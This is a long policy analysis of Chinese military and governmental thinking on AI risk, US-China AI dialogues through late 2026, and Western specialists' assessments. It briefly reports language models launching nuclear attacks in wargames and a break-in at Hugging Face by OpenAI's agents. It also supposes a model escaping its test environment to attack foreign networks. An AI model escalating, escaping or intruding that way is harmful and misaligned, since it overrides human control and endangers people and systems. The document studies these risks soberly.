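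The case for the last stage is thin. One argument is that AI already beats most people in law and biology exams, so it may soon surpass most commanders. Another is that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go without studying human games, beat a program that had learned from them, so AI could learn to predict wars without human experience. But Go players can see the whole board, while in war each side hides its forces and lies about them. Other writers in PLA Daily made much the same objection that year, warning that enemy deception mixes false data with true and that the two are hard to tell apart.

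Most authors expect people and machines to share command. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, writes that PLA thinkers expect "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become the norm, with AI and officers making up for each other's weaknesses. Pollpeter and Kerrigan sorted by theme 52 articles that Party, government and PLA outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. Most authors wanted people to stay in command, especially of strategy, but to exert only limited control over machines in combat. Many seemed to draw on Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide the outcome of wars. A minority thought machines would eventually replace people completely because future war would be too fast and complex for humans.

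Even on the majority view, machines would make many of the decisions in a firefight. Recent wars have increased enthusiasm for military AI. After the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026, a PLA Daily commentary urged the army to integrate AI faster, as Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. The commentary described the campaign as the first to use AI in the entire cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results.

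### Unreliable weapons and runaway wars

Bresnick works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has studied Chinese military writing in detail. He read 130 Chinese journal articles on AI and future war from 2020 to 2022 and closely examined 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and most of the rest came from civilian academics.

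Many of these experts distrusted the technology. They argued that neural networks are dangerous in early-warning systems or nuclear command because nobody can explain how they reach their conclusions. They worried that an enemy could corrupt a system's training data, and that officers would rely too heavily on its recommendations. They also pointed to a shortage of Chinese data. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, its exercises lack the intensity of combat, and some naval experts said parts of the military still kept records on paper.

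Most of the scholars Bresnick cites feared that the new technologies would make war between major powers more likely or harder to contain. According to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, many worried about rapid, uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war. Takagi found similar fears in PLA Daily. Some writers warned that military operations could move faster than political leaders can decide, and others that unmanned weapons could strike first without anyone intending it.

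These articles are better evidence than a diplomat's speech, because their authors wrote in Chinese for other Chinese specialists. An earlier CSET study used 58 such journal articles from 2016 to 2020, partly because critics could dismiss Beijing's official statements as "cheap talk". But Bresnick does not claim that the authors influence the PLA, and some may have censored themselves.

The fears are also partly self-interested. An army that deploys unreliable weapons may lose battles or kill its own soldiers, so it has reason to want machines it can control even if it cares little about global catastrophe. That makes the concern more credible but doesn't guarantee restraint. Bresnick found that the same experts appeared to favour developing these weapons as China's best chance of defeating a stronger opponent.

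In 2021 America's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that China might not be bound by the "rigorous testing and ethical code" that guide the US military. Takagi and Bresnick both observe that the Chinese authors' worries are much like those of American authors. But the experts Bresnick cites also considered the PLA's standards and testing too weak, which lends some support to the commission's point about testing.

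### A weapon, a war or a general AI

"Loss of control" can describe three different dangers in military writing:

| What escapes control | Example | Attention from PLA authors |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon | A drone attacks a target its operator did not choose | Frequent |
| A war | Automated forces on both sides react faster than leaders can negotiate | Frequent |
| A general AI | A system more capable than people can no longer be corrected or stopped | Rare |

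A fix for one danger may not help with another. A commander can ground a faulty drone, but that would not slow an enemy's automated response. Requiring an officer to approve every strike would help with both, but a general AI that escaped from a laboratory could act without that approval.

One of the remarks on controllability that Bresnick lists goes beyond weapons to a worry that people might be unable to control AI systems fully, which could endanger society. The clearest discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, is Rong and Hu (2025), *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a full-page article in PLA Daily on 21 January 2025. The translator of the available English version used AI assistance and then edited the result.

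Both authors teach at the National Defense University. Hu Xiaofeng held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They treat AGI as a greater break with the past than earlier military technology because it could speed up science. They also ask whether people could still supervise a machine that had surpassed them, and cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he has never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. They mention wargames in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks.

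They answer that AI must stay under human control and that developers must align it with human values, but they don't explain how or propose a pause. They want China to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, and their first priorities include learning to cooperate with it and guarding against an enemy using it in a surprise attack. An army that sees AGI mainly as a weapon its rival might use first has a strong reason to build its own.

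The article shows that the idea of uncontrollable AI has reached senior military educators, and that editors at the Central Military Commission's newspaper were willing to publish it. It is not evidence that the PLA has acted on the idea. The translator found no visible follow-up and notes that military discussion in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

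### Commanders and the Party

The Party insists on absolute command of the armed forces, which gives it a reason for caution about AI that is unrelated to superintelligence. Under the PLA's Chairman Responsibility System, authority over operations runs through Xi personally. A machine that opened fire on its own would break that chain of command, as would a system whose advice officers felt unable to question. Because the Party depends on the army's obedience, either failure would be a political problem as well as a military one.

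The Party also restricts the data available to the army's generative AI, which needs a great deal of it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*. Bresnick adds in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralised decision-making may keep the PLA from making full use of AI advisers, since fast recommendations help little if officers must wait for orders from above.

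However, PLA Daily's authors rarely defend human command on the grounds of Party control. For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles, published between January 2018 and June 2026, for keywords and nearby phrases, and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. In the AI articles, arguments about the battlefield and the chain of command outnumbered arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one. The typical argument was that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war.

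Lim warns against making too much of that ratio, because professional responsibility and Party control overlap in the PLA. An officer who defends the commander's authority may also be protecting his profession from political interference. The ratio measures which arguments authors use, not their motives for using them.

The number of articles stating that a commander must have the final say rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of that increase came from more being written about AI in command, since the number of articles linking the two roughly tripled over the same period. Insistence on human authority has therefore held steady while enthusiasm for AI has grown.

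Some authors accept a weaker form of human authority. An article in PLA Daily on New Year's Eve 2024 argued that AI should never replace human judgement and preferred a model in which humans plan and AI executes, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). The same article said that missile defence typically leaves the final decision to human operators, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Yet an AI that executes a plan may still choose when and what to strike, and a weapon could go wrong at that point.

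Party command can also encourage reliance on machines. By early 2026 purges had left the Central Military Commission with two of its seven members, Xi and an officer who had spent his career in discipline inspection. In March 2026, after studying thousands of PLA procurement requests, Bresnick and two colleagues argued that the leadership does not fully trust its officers and may look to AI to compensate for them. Lim finds almost no support for this idea in PLA Daily, and none of the 52 articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan examined proposed using AI to make up for poor officers. If Xi wants AI to replace officers' judgement, he is going against what the PLA has publicly argued for years.

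### What China has promised

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to the UN convention that regulates certain conventional weapons. According to China Justice Observer's *China to Regulate Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, the paper urged countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI and never to use it to start a war or pursue hegemony. The official text, the Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), calls the governance of AI security a common challenge for mankind. The paper made proposals to all countries, and a ban on seeking absolute advantage would restrain the United States, then the stronger power, more than China.

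In a July 2022 working paper, China (2022) linked lethal autonomous weapons to Xi's Global Security Initiative, a broad diplomatic programme. Pollpeter and Kerrigan had concluded in 2021 that China's position at the UN supported only limited arms control for such weapons.

China has also not endorsed recent declarations at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Around 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that China and the United States both declined to sign a list of 20 principles at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The principles included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed.

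China's refusals to sign are evidence against the sincerity of its own proposals, because the principles it rejected resemble those proposals and had no legal force. But a government may object to the forum or to particular clauses, and the United States also declined to sign in 2026. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want restrictions but fear being the only ones to accept them.

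Beijing's arms control white paper of November 2025 repeated the general promises. AI Safety in China reports that the government called for keeping weapon systems under human control, said they need quality control and ways of responding to risks, and reaffirmed its commitment to avoid an AI arms race. The foreign ministry has also advocated a "people-centered approach" to military AI. These texts show a consistent public position over several years, but none gives foreigners a way to check whether China follows it.

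China's most specific commitment concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Peru that "human beings and not artificial intelligence should make decisions" over their use. The agreement is narrow, but it covers the decision where a machine's error would do the most damage. It does not rule out AI in early warning, where a false alarm could mislead the person who decides.

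Two years later, the two governments gave different accounts of a broader understanding. Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent also said they agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

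Rediff (2026) presents this alongside Xinhua's report that Xi urged Trump to cooperate on preventing AI security risks and ensuring that AI "remains under human control". The passage describes Xi's proposal but does not mention military decisions or any agreement.

| | What it covers | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Use of nuclear weapons | Make the decision |
| Bessent on Shenzhen, 2026 | "Any military decisions", or only "major" operations | Be "involved" |
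| Xinhua on Shenzhen, 2026 | AI in general | Keep it under control |

The first of Bessent's two versions would cover a single drone strike, while the second might not. "Involved" is also weaker than "decide", since an officer who watches a screen and rarely objects is involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Until Beijing confirms the military part in its own words, the understanding is better evidence of what Washington wanted to announce than of a Chinese commitment.

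### Purchases and exercises

The PLA is buying AI on a large scale. A CSET study examined 2,857 AI-related defence contract awards published in 2023 and 2024. According to Lim, the procurement requests that Bresnick and his colleagues studied show the PLA developing prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, submarine tracking and decision support. In its December 2024 report on the PLA, the Pentagon said the PLA was aiming for "algorithmic" warfare by 2030 and investing heavily in autonomous vehicles.

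None of this breaks China's promises, because Beijing never promised not to build such systems. A contract for targeting software also doesn't show whether an officer must approve each strike. But the PLA has kept buying the technology despite the warnings in the journals, which supports the racing claim, at least for weapons. The United States also buys such technology despite warnings, and the Chinese experts generally believed that it was ahead.

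Exercises could show whether commanders really keep the final say, but the published evidence from exercises is poor. The Central Military Commission warned against "fabricated training results" in new disciplinary regulations at the end of 2025, so even the leadership doubts some of what its units report. PLA Daily mentioned data fabrication six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Yet Lim found no article connecting officers' fear of reporting bad news with the quality of the data that military AI depends on, perhaps because making that connection would mean criticising Xi's purges.

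The danger is greatest for decision-support systems, which use reports on readiness and supplies, and smaller for systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines. If an anxious officer reported that 90% of his missiles worked when only 60% did, the software would recommend an attack that the unit couldn't carry out, even though the commander who approved it had the final say, as the doctrine requires.

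## What has China agreed with the United States on AI risk?

By early December 2026, China and the United States had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither had accepted any limit on what its companies may build. The talks show that Beijing will discuss the danger, but they only partly test the racing claim because neither government has publicly asked the other to slow down.

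### One meeting in Geneva

The two countries held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following up an understanding Biden and Xi reached in San Francisco. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the delegations discussed AI's risks and global governance. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. China sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania rather than its arms control department.

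Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons followed in November. In July 2026, Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks never had a second round. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the choice of people. The generalist diplomats and White House staff who ran the talks had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them, and the arrangement did not survive the change of president.

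The collapse is therefore poor evidence that China refuses to discuss AI risk, and the meeting is equally poor evidence that it was eager to, because a day of general discussion required very little of China.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the flight home he said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American trade talks with China, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

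Bessent had a narrow aim, a protocol against terrorists and criminals. It would require little of either government, which is probably why both could accept it. Bessent also said that the United States was able to talk because it was ahead, and that it wanted to build American values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official could reasonably have heard this as a plan for American rules.

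On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. Two months later, Asia Society observed that Washington had issued no matching statement. By September the two sides had still signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). At this stage China was more willing than the United States to commit itself publicly.

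### Washington, September 2026

The state broadcaster CCTV reported on 24 September that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had held what the Chinese commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI, during the eighth round of trade consultations in New York. The ministry was counting from the start of the trade mechanism, since the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier.

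Xi was by then in Washington on a state visit. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Chinese account, in which he told Trump that the two sides could continue the AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The two governments then published separate versions of what they had agreed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

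| | White House | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence, which Chinese media call the China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Incidents | A two-way channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of the term in Xinhua's announcement |

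The commitments match almost exactly, so the dispute over the name has little practical effect. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could still mislead English readers, because it sounds like a forum on catastrophic risk, while the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

Neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear how serious an incident must be to warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, the published terms do not settle whether Washington would have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, or whether it would have mattered if the victim had been a Chinese company.

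The two navies have already dealt with a similar problem. They have written rules for encounters at sea and in the air and review each year how well both sides follow them, most recently in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The AI channel has no published rules of that kind.

A more basic limit is that the channel only works after something has gone wrong, as Gilad Abiri notes in a November commentary for Caixin. He welcomes it as a good first step, but wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

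### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that in the next stage he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about their differences. China has not published a matching list of expectations.

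Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to a Xinhua report in Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report does not record that Trump accepted this proposal.

At the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful".

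The next day, at the White House, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". "Problem is, it may be too super", he said of the technology, as KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when officials would negotiate them.

Trump could reject worldwide rules and still accept a deal between two countries without contradicting himself. China prefers to work through the UN and its own World AI Cooperation Organization but has not refused a bilateral arrangement. The two positions are therefore closer than the speeches suggest. However, "joint guardrails" is so far only Trump's description, and the understanding on military decisions is only Bessent's account, which appears in no written statement from the talks.

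### Did the working session meet?

Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue in November. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported on 21 November that the two sides had scheduled it for the 27th and that their teams had been settling the agenda and participants online and in person. No public account of a session on that date had appeared by 4 December. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the meeting.

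The silence is notable because trade talks were proceeding normally that week. A new agriculture working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the commerce ministry described the talks publicly the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

But the wider relationship was getting worse. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on China, and Beijing reserved the right to respond, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). American agencies then warned companies that new Chinese regulations could lead to the seizure of their assets, and the Chinese commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards, Sky News Arabia reported. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

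Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In Shenzhen they had also agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Global Times report on that plan does not mention AI.

### What the agreements contain

Both governments have put in writing that they will:

- hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI
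- set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents
- hold a further round by, or in, November 2026

The other elements each appear in only one side's account. Only American officials have described an exchange of testing methods, joint guardrails or an understanding on military decisions, and only the Chinese account of Shenzhen includes the request for coordination to keep AI under human control.

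Neither version limits computing power, the abilities of models or the release of model weights. Neither provides for inspections or any other way for each country to check what the other is doing, and neither mentions a slowdown. An agreement to alert each other could still save lives if, for example, a runaway agent began to spread through networks in both countries, but it would not stop anyone from building such an agent.

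### Chips and copied models

China's main complaint is about American export controls, and a new dispute broke out just before Shenzhen. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been able to rent in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Licensed sales have not eased the tension much. Around the time of the May summit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip by about ten Chinese companies, each allowed up to 75,000. The rules require a share of the revenue to go to the American government and the chips to pass through the United States for testing. According to the Fudan analysis, these conditions made Beijing worry about tampering and hidden backdoors. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May. According to TechRadar,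 Bessent said in November that there was a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to its effort to build its own chips.

American officials, for their part, complain that Chinese companies copy American models through distillation. Shortly before the May summit, the White House science office issued a memorandum alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", based mainly in China, to do this.

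This makes cooperation on safety testing harder. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a model's safety without access to it, but officials in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology. By July the Commerce Department had used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because it feared that foreign adversaries could jailbreak it. The ban would also have applied to Chinese evaluators.

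### Nobody in charge

Asia Society argues that mistrust is only part of the problem. It found a gap between expertise and authority in both Washington and Beijing, and says this also leaves the talks with no obvious body to lead them.

Bessent's Treasury has done little work on AI and has only a small staff for the talks. CAISI has the expertise but little political influence. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days after he started, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Two months later officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations.

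The American system for testing models is also becoming more secret. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release so that it can test the model's hacking ability. The benchmark will be classified because publishing the threshold could reveal American cyber capabilities. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would therefore probably leave out the tests that matter most to American officials.

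He Lifeng faces a similar problem in Beijing, because he oversees finance and trade while other leaders oversee the bodies that would have to carry out an AI agreement. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission above the CAC, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees the industry ministry. CnAISDA tests no models, so CAISI has no direct Chinese counterpart.

Putting the dialogue under the trade talks gives it an advantage over the Geneva talks, because He and Bessent both have their leaders' attention. But disputes over tariffs could then disrupt the work on AI safety. Asia Society expects any working arrangement to take one to two years, and suggests starting with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Neither government wants other countries or terrorists to learn how to make these weapons from an AI model, whereas cyberattacks are more contentious because Washington accuses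 China of hacking American infrastructure.

### Concern about risk or relief from controls

On one reading, China wants these talks because its leaders fear what AI might do. Xi's words in Shenzhen closely match his remarks at home in July, and he repeated them three days after a new American restriction, when he could have withheld them in protest. Some scholars who advise Beijing also take the most alarming scenarios seriously. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said AI had already begun to improve itself, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. The Chinese experts there opposed a slowdown but welcomed cooperation with the United States on safety.

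The other reading is that Beijing wants relief from American restrictions and that safety talks are a respectable way to ask for it. According to the Fudan analysis, chips are the most practical and easily checked test of whether both sides are sincere about the AI dialogue. Bessent also attributed China's interest in guardrails to self-interest, saying in May that China was interested because the United States was ahead. Chinese state media treated the September call for a slowdown as a plan for containment, which also fits this reading.

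Weak demand for H200 chips complicates the second reading. If Beijing mainly wanted American chips, it could have encouraged its companies to buy the ones on offer. Fudan's answer is that China will not treat conditional licences as a substitute for fair market access. If so, Beijing wants the controls removed, a larger demand that Washington is unlikely to grant in return for a dialogue.

The two motives can exist together, and the agreements so far are consistent with either. Joining a dialogue and opening a channel carry little risk for Beijing, but using the channel would carry more. If a Chinese model escaped its test environment and attacked a foreign network, a government interested only in chips would have a strong reason to keep quiet, since the news would strengthen the case for export controls. Beijing would probably know about a serious case, given its reporting rules for cybersecurity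 incidents. A prompt warning to Washington would therefore be strong evidence of concern about AI risk.

A country can report accidents and still race, so accident reporting is a weak test of the claim that China is racing. China has so far accepted the modest commitments that Washington was willing to make, and Trump, not Xi, rejected global rules in Shenzhen. But neither country has publicly proposed a limit that both could verify.

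## How do Western China specialists read the record?

Western specialists on Chinese AI policy mostly agree on the basic facts. Chinese regulators put controlling content first, companies publish little about their models' dangerous abilities, and official warnings about losing control of AI have become more explicit since 2024. The specialists disagree mainly about how seriously to take the warnings, though they also dispute a few facts.

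### Carnegie: real concern, and growing

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment have made the most sustained case that Chinese concern is real, though they argue more that it is growing than that it is strong. In August 2024 Sheehan judged that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied up with geopolitical competition. A month later Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, introduced an interview with him by suggesting that Chinese attitudes might be at a turning point. In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer still found that China gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". But they thought the technical detail of TC260's second framework might mean Beijing was starting to act on what had been mostly symbolic talk.

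Sheehan asked people involved in that framework what its safety passages meant. They said the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it. Their answer is believable because officials who had written the passages only for show would have had little reason to admit this.

He told ChinaTalk in May 2026 that Chinese companies' testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near the level" of the American laboratories. His explanation is that Chinese companies already have many regulatory duties and don't add voluntary tests, while American companies had few duties and put their effort into voluntary work. That can't be the whole reason, because xAI and Meta were as lightly regulated as the other American companies and still got a D for safety from the Future of Life Institute.

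### Asia Society: concern that stops short of the companies

Two contributors to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) came away from the July 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC) with different impressions. Alvin Wang Graylin writes that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules, not as a research priority. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Loss of control over AI was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, and developers already found the existing rules burdensome.

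Several people also told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe because companies short of computing power skimp on testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so. The argument has some force, since tests do use chips, but a company short of chips still decides what share of them goes to testing.

At the same conference, Paul Triolo described a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking since 2025. He called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking, and a leading safety researcher joked to him that they "could have been written by me". Triolo thinks foreigners were mistaken to look for a single Chinese safety institute, because the Chinese government usually spreads such work over several bodies, as it does in semiconductors and biotechnology. He says the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the testing tools, including OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks, while groups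 in Beijing work out which risks to test for.

Triolo also identifies the weak point of this arrangement. He found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's unreleased model, and the laboratory develops competing models itself. His account is compatible with Graylin's because Graylin was describing companies and regulators, while Triolo was describing the safety institutions, whose expertise has grown faster than their authority.

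In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, similarly argues that Americans debate safety against speed while China debates control against speed. Her main evidence is the September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the state security minister. He put political security first among six categories of AI risk, warning that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. Lee finds that the people who study frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. But she acknowledges that the CAC, which she places on the control side, also supervises the committee that wrote the warnings about loss of control. An agency that wants political control also has its own reason to want AI systems that obey.

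Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes the lack of urgency to China's position in the AI race. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), he writes that Chinese companies are working on AI that improves itself but believe runaway improvement is a long way off because they are short of chips. Policymakers seem to agree, so they have no reason to accept a slowdown. Confidence in the state may also contribute. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), the journalist Lily Kuo writes that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. That might stop an agent running on Chinese servers but would not stop copies of an open-weight model abroad.

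### *Red Lines*: a threat whatever Beijing says

Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, formerly led AI policy in a State Department office. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) argues that advanced Chinese AI already threatens American security, and that officials should judge it by what it can do, not by how far it trails American models. A model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American one is better. He thinks policy built on rankings makes Washington complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

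He sorts the risks by what the AI affects (physical force, beliefs or economic power) and by how the danger reaches Americans. The Party may use a system directly, or the system may spread abroad and make other countries dependent on it. The evidence closest to catastrophic risk concerns hacking and biology:

- **Hacking.** On a benchmark called CyBench, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking could do simple security tasks but needed human help with complex attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5 could do some of the work of a mid-level operator alone. R1 refused harmful hacking requests less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5.
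- **Biology.** R1 scored 38.6% on the text questions of a virology test on which human experts averaged 22.6%.
- **Refusals.** When companies moved to reasoning models, refusals of harmful biology questions collapsed, from 98% to 6% in Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96% to 7% in ByteDance's Doubao models. They recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the fall.

Remler calls such models "recklessly permissive by default". His strongest evidence is the sharp drop in refusals, because it shows companies releasing new models without protections that the old ones had. He infers that developers patch their models to improve their published scores. If he is right, outside testing seems to improve Chinese models, which is an argument for more of it.

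Other parts of his case go further than his evidence. He concludes that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risk, although he reports that Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking refuse most harmful biology questions. He also says that ideological alignment deepens with each new model. The figures support this for DeepSeek, whose R1 model repeated Party talking points in 9.3% of its Chinese-language answers and whose update four months later did so in 25.7%. But they cover only one model each from Moonshot (25%) and Alibaba (14%), which isn't enough to show a trend at either company.

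Remler admits that independent tests of Chinese systems are scarce, that the most rigorous studies of AI and biological weapons exclude these systems, and that nobody knows how test scores translate into actual misuse. His CyBench chart also mixes scores from different testing set-ups, some of them the companies' own, and better tools raise a model's score on identical tasks. The gap between the countries is therefore uncertain, though this matters less for an argument about absolute abilities.

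Remler mostly sets aside uncontrolled AI behaviour because that risk may not be unique to Chinese systems, so his main argument would hold even if Xi were deeply afraid of losing control of AI. The argument supports the claim that Chinese developers are careless, but it has almost no bearing on the claim that China's leaders don't believe in the risk.

### Safety talk as diplomacy

Julian Gewirtz, formerly the US National Security Council's senior director for China, told ChinaTalk that China at first gave the Biden administration's proposal to discuss AI safety "the cold shoulder", partly because of export controls. He said Beijing agreed after realising that the world expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside.

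Remler is harsher. He argues that Beijing leaves the term "AI safety" undefined abroad to hide its authoritarian meaning at home, and he calls advocates of safety cooperation "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses it. Graylin sets out a milder sceptical case, in which Beijing gives up little and Washington a lot in every opening. For example, removing a Chinese company from an American trade blacklist would give China real capability in return for goodwill.

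Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about China's motives but wrong about the consequences. He thinks a shared vocabulary for AI incidents, or tests that both countries recognise, would help whatever Beijing's reasons. His precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, whose parties expected to remain adversaries. Diplomatic motives explain China's speeches abroad well, but they do not easily explain why the government added AI to its domestic emergency plan, or why Chen published his essay in a Chinese cybersecurity magazine.

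### Concordia AI's position

Concordia AI provides much of the material the other specialists use, but it isn't neutral. It has offices in Beijing and Singapore, promotes AI safety, and helped the Shanghai AI Laboratory write its red lines. Its founder, Brian Tse, says that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritise them differently, according to the Singaporean news outlet Channel NewsAsia (CNA). That may be true of the experts, but Graylin's interviews suggest that many companies don't share their priorities.

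Concordia AI works in Beijing, so it has reasons not to accuse officials of bad faith, and its silence on that subject means little. It also has an interest in showing that the Chinese safety field matters. Its factual reporting is easier to trust because others can check it. Concordia published the American and Chinese accounts of National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan's August 2024 visit to Beijing side by side, and the Chinese account included a promise of a second round of AI talks. Concordia reported that promise accurately, but the second round never took place. Remler is deeply suspicious of Beijing's safety language, yet he uses Concordia's test scores in his chart.

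### What each method can show

By reading documents, specialists can establish what the state said, when, and with what authority, and anyone who reads Chinese can check their findings. But readers of ChinAI vote on which text the newsletter translates next, so English speakers see more of what already interests them. Censorship also affects what people publish. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, points out that China tightly restricts public discussion of organised crime and terrorism. A lack of published worry about terrorists using AI is therefore weak evidence that nobody worries.

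Interviews can reveal doubts and reasons that official texts leave out, but the people who speak to foreigners often want something. Graylin's sources most often asked for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and trade lists. They could also be wrong about their own government. Heads of laboratories told him that they faced no official pressure to stop publishing model weights, but Reuters and the Financial Times were already reporting that Beijing might restrict exports of advanced models, and a draft followed in October. Graylin had suggested that the laboratories might not have been told, that officials might disagree, or that the planned restriction might be narrow.

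Testing models avoids both problems, because researchers can see a downloaded model's answers regardless of what its makers or the censors say. But tests can't reveal a company's motives or the work it keeps private. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek tests its models internally for frontier risks and doesn't publish the results.

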